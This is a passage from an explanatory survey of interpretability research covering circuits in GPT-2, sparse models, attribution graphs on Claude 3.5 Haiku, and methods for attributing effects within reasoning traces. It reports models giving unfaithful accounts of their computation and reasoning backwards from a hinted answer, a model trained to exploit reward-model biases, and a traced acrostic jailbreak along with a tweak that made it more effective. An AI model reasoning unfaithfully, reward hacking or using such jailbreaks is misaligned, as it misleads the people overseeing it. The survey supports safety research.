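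Surprisingly, two heads in the last layers lower the score of the right name. The researchers speculated that this keeps the model from being overconfident. When they disabled all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. This is an early example of the self-repair that Google DeepMind's team lists among its reasons for pessimism about reverse-engineering.

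With these backup heads, the finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it by mean ablation, which replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the margin. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two that lower the right name's score, did about as well, so this test is a poor way to tell whether anything is missing. They therefore added a harder one. If $F$ is the average margin, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit, then for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the difference

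$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally when they lose the same heads. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst sets, however, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

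The researchers also left the MLP blocks unexplained. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model fail. The researchers also couldn't explain why the four heads that suppress John attend where they do. A preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, suggested that it does something more complicated.

Wang and colleagues' account predicted a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John slightly lowered it. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The study is good evidence that researchers can trace a real behaviour through a real model, but it has no direct bearing on safety because GPT-2's handling of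 indirect objects was not a safety concern.

Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because answers are easy to score and results can be compared with a known circuit. But the circuit is now so well known that an AI agent asked to find it may simply remember it, which is a problem for anyone testing automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of head and credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

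### Training models to have small circuits

An attention head is a large unit, and the same head may do several unrelated jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, worked with single neurons and single weights instead. They made this manageable by training new models in which nearly all the weights are zero.

Researchers trained sparse models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the fraction until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A neuron with very few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many parts of the network, so this restriction favors neurons with simple functions.

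To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They attached an on/off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel and each place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task below a fixed level. A node that is off outputs its average over all the training data. This form of mean ablation removes more information than the one in the GPT-2 study, where the averages preserved the grammar of each sentence. When the team disabled only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for their tasks, at least by this measure.

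One of the circuits closes strings in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening mark, and another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's output from there, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The researchers drew the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

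A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average means deeper nesting. This suggests that the circuit may fail on very long lists, where brackets make up a small share of the text and the average falls. The researchers used this insight to find errors on long nested lists in the full model, and ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been trained to be interpretable, made the same kind of error. These results are more convincing evidence for the circuit than a good score under ablation.

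Across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to interpret, but the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. The team does not expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

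Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to use a sparse model to explain an existing one. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a sparse model only on text that involves deception or refusal, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does. So far the results support only the method, not this safety application.

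### How researchers build an attribution graph

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

The researchers first build a more readable copy of the model, called a replacement model. To do this, they train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses features to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks. Like an SAE, it has only a few features active at a time, but it imitates what the blocks compute instead of reconstructing the activations at one point. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace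 a series of near-identical steps. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The best copy of a smaller research model matched the original's top choice of next token only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run, and add "error nodes" that make up the remaining difference at each step. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

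Fixing the attention weights also makes the mathematics much simpler, because the direct effect of one feature on another is now just a multiplication. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ sums up all the direct routes between the two. The total input to a feature is the sum of the connections leading to it. Together, these connections form the attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the next token.

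Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers remove the ones that matter least to the output. They take the absolute values of the connections, rescale them so that those leading into each node add up to one, and put them in a matrix $N$. The total influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $N$ covers direct connections, $N^2$ covers routes with two steps, and so on. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. There may still be hundreds of nodes. A researcher labels the features by reading texts that activate them, and groups those with similar roles by hand.

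The graph describes the copy, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in the original and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In a broader test on pairs of features, predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. The graphs are more reliable for the outline of a mechanism than for its details.

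### Two steps in one pass, and a rhyme chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as working through Texas.

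Lindsey and colleagues then tested each part. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features largely unaffected, but the model no longer named a capital. In the best test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is hard to explain unless the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

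The example mainly validates the method, since naming state capitals is harmless. But it also confirms that a model can take a reasoning step without writing it down, which limits what anyone can learn from its written reasoning.

The researchers found a longer-range example in poetry. They gave the model a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of that line and only then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

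The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" earlier in the line, because a comparison could lead naturally to a rabbit. The same change to the features had no effect at other positions, so the line break was the position that mattered. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan.

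The ability to plan a rhyme is relevant to safety because a model that can choose the end of a sentence before starting it might also settle on a conclusion before writing the argument. The experiment does not show how far ahead the model can plan, because a line of verse has only a few words. Each graph also explains only one token and takes the text already sampled as given, so no single graph covers the whole line. For this poem, the researchers made separate graphs for "rabbit" and "like".

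### When the written arithmetic is not the arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. One group of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph of its computation contained nothing like this.

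Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but develops its method of adding during training without anyone describing it. This seems a better account than deception. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The case is good evidence against relying on a model's description of its own computation, but weaker evidence against relying on reasoning written before the answer.

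The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning on some other math problems. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it finding the square root of 64, as its text implied. It couldn't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, and claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the number appeared to be a guess, though the researchers could not rule out some computation their method missed.

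They then told the model that someone had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the written reasoning arrived at that one instead. With the square root, the model reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

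The text would mislead anyone who relied on it to check the model's work, so this is a safety finding, though a small one. Without tracing anything, the researchers could have changed the hint and seen from the results that the model was following it. The graph also showed how the model used the hint, but not why the model paid attention to it at all, since the method takes attention weights as given. The researchers also chose the problem with a clear idea of what they would find, so it was an easier test than looking for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

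### Hidden goals, jailbreaks and invented facts

The hidden-goal study is closer to a real safety audit. It used a variant of the model from Samuel Marks and colleagues' auditing experiment. Developers often train a language model with a second model, called a reward model, that scores its responses, and reward models have biases. Marks and colleagues gave their model fictional documents describing such biases, trained it to exploit some of them, and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

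Anthropic's researchers found a feature that represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts without the chat formatting. This suggests that training had tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, about law schools, the model ended 42% of its responses by advising the user to call the emergency services and 56% by advising them to vote. The same intervention cut these figures to 6% and zero.

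So the features did influence the behaviour, and finding them would be valuable in an audit. But the researchers already knew the goal. They had also trained their transcoder on data that included the fictional documents, which gave it a good chance of learning a feature for them. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have neither advantage.

The researchers also traced a jailbreak that asks the model to join the first letters of several words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word and began to answer, and refused only in its next sentence. The graph suggests that separate features contributed the letters, and that the model did not represent the whole word until it had written it. Once it had started a sentence, its tendency to finish it grammatically competed with its tendency to refuse. Features for the start of a new sentence then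 helped it switch to refusing, so the researchers asked the model not to use punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. The finding is useful for safety, and it also shows how much can depend on what happens between passes, because the model recognised the request only after its own output had become part of its input.

Another circuit helps stop the model from inventing facts. In conversations, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. When asked what sport an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it did not know. When the researchers activated the features for knowing the answer, it named a sport. The same features were weakly active when the model wrongly credited a well-known AI researcher with someone else's paper, so the familiar name may have activated them even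 though the model did not know the answer. This finding is more relevant to reliability than to deliberate misbehaviour, but it suggests a cause for a common failure.

### Success on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify. The cases they published came from that quarter, and even in those they had explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

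Many of the failures involve attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, an attribution graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because that name came earlier, but not how the model found the right place in the text. Elhage and colleagues had explained how this happens in their toy models four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might count as a step backwards in this respect. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter next to the correct answer, but not how the model identified that answer.

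In other cases, most of the nodes are error nodes. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with erratic capital letters and scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a worry for safety work because people trying to get round a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

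When the method works, an experienced researcher may spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and have a clear overall picture in an hour or two, though the follow-up experiments take longer. Someone first has to train the transcoder, which is expensive. Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits. They thought it had a very significant chance of missing the computation that mattered, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

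### How far the limits have moved since

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace circuits much more easily, and the basic method does not depend on one company's models or staff. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later collaborated on replications and extensions. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

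Researchers may not always need to train an expensive transcoder before tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons describe its activations as sparsely as SAE features do, and they built a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons. This is somewhat surprising, because Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially worse than transcoder features on their measures of interpretability. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the first compares neurons with SAE features and the second compares them with transcoder features.

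Attention has been harder to explain. Gao and colleagues say a 2025 follow-up by Harish Kamath and others made progress in explaining attention weights through pairs of features, but that the explanations are usually still complicated because the computation is spread over many heads. The alternative is to train the model further to make its attention sparse, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. This training reorganises the model's computation, which the study treats as an expected benefit. That is reasonable for someone who plans to use the new model rather than explain the original.

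There has been more progress on automating the manual work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a simple system that uses language models to label and group features. It produced useful annotations, and might eventually let researchers search large numbers of graphs for interesting ones. However, the main comparison used only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the system ignores where each feature occurs in the network and the prompt. Newer applications also still rely on people for the final step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images, but human experts work out the final circuit from each graph.

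*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same size limit for weight-sparse models as Gao and colleagues, and some researchers are trying different restrictions. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only the most active neurons in each MLP block contribute, instead of removing weights. Most of its neurons have a single clear meaning, and making the model moderately wider can compensate for very sparse activity. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes another design meant to make interpretable models more efficient. These designs may prove more efficient, but one could help explain a frontier model only if a company adopted it from the start of training.

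Circuits may also become useful for controlling models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. That could save safety researchers much trial and error, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The estimate that circuit tracing succeeds on one prompt in four dates from March 2025 and applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much less capable model than Anthropic's current ones. Easier tools and cheaper labelling alone do not raise that rate, because most known failures come from attention and from computation that the features do not capture.

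## A maths solution that single-pass tools cannot explain

Google DeepMind's team describes a maths solution that it does not know how to reverse-engineer in an appendix to its companion post. A model spends 50 sentences on an approach that doesn't work. It writes "Wait, I'm not too sure about that", checks its work for five sentences, concludes that something is wrong and proposes a different approach. After another 40 sentences it reaches the right answer. It spends 15 more sentences checking the answer, repeats it, and gives it to the user. The team wants to find the circuit that led to that answer.

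### Which forward pass to study

Single-pass tools treat the prompt and everything the model has already written as fixed, so a researcher has to choose which pass to study. The natural choice is the one that produced the answer the user saw. Studying this pass would probably show the model copying the answer from the end of its trace, which doesn't explain how the model found the answer. The model might instead have ignored its trace and worked out the answer afresh, or memorised it in training. If the answer is several tokens long, the researcher has several passes to study, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

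The answer also appears twice in the trace, before and after the final check. The pass that first produced it might combine the last two of the 40 sentences of working. Studying that pass would explain the end of the calculation but not how the model reached that point. The pass that repeated the answer might draw on the check or copy the earlier answer. Studying it would not show whether the model needed the check to settle on its answer or had already settled on it.

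The hard part may have come earlier. The pass that produced "Wait" could show why the model hesitated, but the model had not yet checked its work. The passes that produced the five sentences of checking could show how it recognised the mistake, but not how it found a better approach. The passes that proposed the second approach could show where the new plan came from, but not why the model had abandoned the first.

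Studying each of these passes answers a different question, so no single pass explains the whole solution. This is less of a problem for someone with a narrow question, such as why the model hesitated, because that question already identifies the pass to study. But people who investigate misbehaviour often start with a bad action and don't know which earlier sentence led to it.

### From 100 serial steps to 100,000

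The DeepMind team also compares how many serial steps a model can perform in one pass and over a whole reasoning trace. If a layer's attention and MLP blocks count as one step each, a model with 50 layers can perform about $50 \times 2 = 100$ serial steps in one pass. Each new token allows another 100 steps that build on the last, so a trace of 1,000 tokens allows about $1{,}000 \times 100 = 100{,}000$. By the same count, the model in *Thought Anchors* could perform about 400,000 in an average response.

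These figures are upper limits, since a model may write many tokens that do not advance its reasoning. Later passes can also read earlier passes' activations through attention, but without the written tokens this would never give more than 100 steps.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this idea precise. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform between one interpretable step, such as a written token, and the next. They count simple operations on at most two numbers, so adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, they calculate that a pass over $T$ tokens has a depth of at most

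$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

This number is not comparable with the DeepMind team's 100, because each block contains many simple operations. Under the formula, doubling the input's length adds only eight operations to the limit, while generating text adds another whole pass for every token.

The difference may allow new kinds of algorithm. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems, including certain planning problems, can be solved reasonably fast step by step but have no low-depth solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. If so, some of what a model does over a long trace has no single-pass equivalent for researchers to find. Ordinary scaling is unlikely to close the gap soon. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a similar measure mostly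 follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years.

### How a later layer can affect an earlier one

Suppose a feature in layer 40 represents doubt about the first approach and makes the model more likely to write "Wait". If the model writes it, the word becomes an input to the next pass and goes through layer 1. Layer 40 has then affected layer 1, which cannot happen within a single pass.

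Attribution graphs rely on the order of the layers. Researchers start at the output, work back through the layers, and stop at the input tokens. In a graph for the word after "Wait", "Wait" is one of those inputs, so the graph leaves out every effect the doubt feature had by causing the model to write "Wait".

A researcher could instead copy the network for every token and join the copies into one long graph. Nothing in this graph would run backwards, because layer 40 of one copy would lead to layer 1 of the next. But a trace of 1,000 tokens would need about 100,000 steps, and Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs already predicted effects poorly across many layers of a single pass. The joins between copies would also differ from the connections within a pass, where the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication. An effect on the next pass's input has to go through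 the random choice of a token.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much an output changes for a tiny change in an activation. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing "Wait". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Wait" if the number is below 0.30. If a researcher strengthens the doubt feature slightly and raises the chance to 31%, the model switches to "Wait" for 1% of the possible random numbers and writes the same word as before for the rest. As the change gets smaller, the share of runs it affects approaches zero, so the gradient is zero in almost every run.

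However, the change does affect the model's average success rate. If the model solves the problem 90% of the time after "Wait" and 40% of the time otherwise, that rate rises from 55% to 55.5%. The ordinary gradient misses this increase because it is computed through individual runs, not through their probabilities.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, in conference slides on interpreting reasoning models, list "stochastic", "discrete" and "non-differentiable" as separate difficulties, so randomness is only part of the problem. Always choosing the most likely token would remove the randomness, but the output would still jump from one token to another. Developers face the same barrier in training. Sheffield and colleagues point out that gradients in current reasoning training never pass from the input of one forward pass back to the output of the previous one. Some latent reasoning models avoid the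 barrier because they sample no tokens between steps.

### Hold the rest of the trace fixed, or write it again

Researchers can edit the trace directly, without using gradients. For example, they can replace the doubtful sentence with "Good, that works." They then have to decide what to do with the rest of the trace.

If the researchers keep the rest of the original trace, they can compare the two versions token by token. But the edited trace is off-policy, because the model appears to approve its work and then look for a mistake in it. If they let the model rewrite the rest, the continuation is on-policy, but it may take a third approach that never reaches the sentences they wanted to compare. Two continuations of the unedited trace would also differ from each other, so a single comparison proves little. Resampling many times, as Bogdan and colleagues do, can show that a sentence mattered,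 but not what computation it set off.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how the parts of a reasoning trace depend on one another. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the trace into units such as sentences and, by default, leaves out one unit at a time. It then fits linear equations for how the probability of each unit depends on the earlier ones. Across four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods did. The paper describes both linear equations and single omissions as limited. For instance, if either of two warning signs in the maths solution was enough to make the model reconsider, leaving out one at a time would make both look unimportant.

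### A proposal to use policy gradients

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, already has a way to estimate gradients when a model makes random choices. One proposal uses this method to find circuits that act over a whole trace.

The proposal starts from an existing single-pass method. It treats the network as a graph whose edges are connections between components, and gives each edge $j$ a setting $z_j$ between 0 and 1. If $v_j(x)$ is the value the edge carries on the real input and $v_j(x')$ its value on an altered input, the edge now carries

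$$z_j\,v_j(x) + (1-z_j)\,v_j(x')$$

An edge works normally when its $z_j$ is 1 and carries only the altered value when $z_j$ is 0, as in activation patching. A loss $D$ measures how far the network with these settings, $H_z$, departs from the original. The method averages the gradient of the loss with respect to each $z_j$ over several settings between 0 and 1, then uses the results to choose the circuit's edges. This takes much less computation than testing edges one by one.

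Over a trace, the loss $L$ becomes an average over all the texts $x_{1:T}$ that $H_z$ might write. The proposal gives its gradient as

$$\nabla_z L = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}\sim H_z}\left[D \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log H_z(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\right]$$

This is the score-function formula, the basis of what researchers call policy gradients. For each sampled text, it measures how a small change in $z$ would alter the probability of the tokens in that text, and weights the result by the loss. No gradient has to pass through the choice of a token. In the "Wait" example, with the success rate in place of the loss and $p$ as the chance of writing "Wait", the same formula gives

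$$p \cdot 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\cdot 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} = 0.5$$

This is correct, since one extra percentage point of "Wait" adds half a point of success.

The formula in the proposal is incomplete, however. Changing $z$ affects which text the network writes, but it can also affect the loss on the same text, because $D$ compares the outputs of the two networks and one of them depends on $z$. The full gradient is

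$$\nabla_z L = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}\sim H_z}\left[D \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z \log H_z(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) + \nabla_z D\right]$$

If the network samples no tokens, the sum is empty and the missing term is the entire gradient, as in the single-pass method. The error is easy to correct because the text stays fixed in the missing term, so ordinary gradients work. The term is zero if the loss depends only on the text, for example on whether the final answer is right.

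Choosing the altered input is harder. The GPT-2 researchers could replace the names in a short sentence and keep its grammar. In the proposal, the altered text has to grow with each new trace, and 40 sentences of maths have no obvious altered version.

The estimates are also noisy. In the "Wait" example, one run gives an estimate of about 3.3, −1.4 or 0, although the true value is 0.5. Averaging 100 runs still leaves a standard error of about 0.18, even with only one uncertain word. A real trace contains thousands of sampled tokens, and each can add noise.

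A commenter was reasonably persuaded that the method might work but worried about butterfly effects, in which a small change early in a long trace has large, unpredictable consequences. The reply was that if traces are truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the average outcome. This is too strong, because a few hundred runs can give a reasonably good estimate of a success rate, however erratic the individual traces are. The rest of the reply is more convincing. Individual neurons may have fairly stable effects even if this estimate of their gradients is unstable, and it might then be better to compare many traces generated with and without a neuron. But doing this for every component would lose the speed that makes gradients attractive. The proposal's author had not implemented it, partly because open-source software made that awkward.

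### What researchers have built since

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest implementation, and also combines policy gradients with averaging over intermediate settings. It scores neurons and SAE features instead of edges, so it produces a ranked list rather than a circuit. Its rewards depend only on the text, which makes the term missing from the earlier proposal zero. It doesn't need an altered trace because it compares each activation with zero.

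The calculation took two hours on one GPU for a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues switched off the top-ranked features, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 63% to 28.8%. Switching off random features lowered it only to 59.8%. With the top-ranked features off, the model's score on a test that did not require reasoning fell only from 12.1 to 10.8. The top-ranked features therefore have a large effect that is fairly specific to reasoning.

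Li and colleagues also tested the ranking against a more direct measurement, in which they switched off random groups of neurons and recorded which removals did the most damage. On a model whose traces averaged about 4,000 tokens, 24.6% of their method's top neurons were also among the top neurons in this measurement. For integrated gradients, a standard method that they applied with the generated text held fixed, the overlap was 6.6%, practically the same as the 6.4% for a random choice. This fits the DeepMind team's argument, although the methods also differ in what they are meant to explain, since integrated gradients is used here to find causes of the answer's probability and Li and colleagues' method to find causes of success.

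To reduce noise, Li and colleagues compare each trace's reward with the average for a small group of traces on the same question, then combine the scores from many questions. They report that estimates from ten questions or fewer are unreliable. Researchers can use the resulting list to see what helps a model with maths in general, but not to determine whether "Wait" was the turning point in a particular solution.

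In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) extend activation patching instead. They ran a model with half a billion parameters on simple word problems, with and without written reasoning. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each reasoning token into the run without reasoning, just before it gave its answer. No single head had a meaningful effect, but copying a selected set together moved the model towards the behaviour it showed with reasoning. Each token position took about 30 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, a trace of average length from *Thought Anchors* would take about 35 hours, even with such a small model. The experiment also targets only the final answer, so it does not explain how the model wrote the reasoning.

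Other researchers still use attribution graphs but build many small ones. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes a separate graph for each reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens to produce a compact graph for a sentence. *GraphGhost* (2025) connects its graphs by working back from the answer towards the question. It finds the tokens that contributed to the answer, makes a graph for each one the model generated, and repeats the process. In the maths solution, this could trace the final answer back to its first appearance and then into the working.

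A simpler approach follows influence between tokens without identifying features inside the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the intermediate text, so a word in the question gets credit for its indirect contribution. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that reason about images, because methods that follow only direct or short routes give too much credit to the reasoning and too little to the image. The first method works best when it allows only positive influence, which would suit the maths solution badly because the model's doubts mattered there by making it less likely to continue with its initial approach.

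Linking passes this way deals with the copying problem, but it still starts from a trace the model has already written. It can show how "Wait" contributed to the later text, but not whether the model would have found the mistake without it. The DeepMind team suggests using resampling to find the most important steps, then studying those with standard tools. If resampling showed that the doubtful sentence mattered, an attribution graph for "Wait" could help explain why the model wrote it.

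## Measuring which sentences in a reasoning trace matter

Researchers need to know what a model would have written without a sentence like "Wait, I'm not too sure about that" to find out whether it changed the outcome of a solution. Bogdan and colleagues set out to measure such a sentence's effect in June 2025, in a project supervised mainly by Neel Nanda. They call sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a trace "thought anchors".

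They mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained on the output of its much larger R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition maths problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a much easier or harder problem, nearly every attempt would end the same way, so no sentence could make much difference. For each problem they kept one trace that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

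GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. About a third were calculations, and a fifth recalled facts or formulas. Another 15.5% were plans, and 14% expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step.

### A wrong turn in a base-16 problem

One problem is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The model multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count.

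Sentence 12 is a plan to make sure "by actually converting the number or at least checking if there's any leading zero". Sentence 13 is a suggestion to calculate its decimal value first. The model then gets 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and therefore needs 19 bits.

One way to look for the turning point is to interrupt the model after every sentence and make it answer at once. Following earlier researchers, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace, added words that introduce a final answer, collected 100 answers, and measured how much the mix of answers changed from one sentence to the next. Calculations had the largest effect. But forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13, where the model first proposes converting the number, because the model hasn't yet worked out the result. It instead credits a later line that completes the sum, even if the model was bound to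 write that line once it had chosen the method.

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish the trace. The share of the 100 continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12. It rose sharply after sentence 13, which had more influence on the answer than any other sentence in the trace.

Many readers would probably have chosen sentence 12, which mentions both the conversion and the leading zero that explains the mistake. In one alternative to sentence 13, the model wrote that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary. That continuation still ended in a wrong answer, even though it showed the leading zero.

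### Counterfactual importance

To turn this into a score, let $S_i$ be a sentence in the original trace and $T_i$ the sentence the model writes in its place when it resumes from just before that point. Let $A_{S_i}$ be the final answer when the researchers keep $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answer when they don't. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

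where $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same. Suppose a problem has only one plausible wrong answer, and replacing a sentence lowers the chance of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.3. The divergence is then

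$$0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

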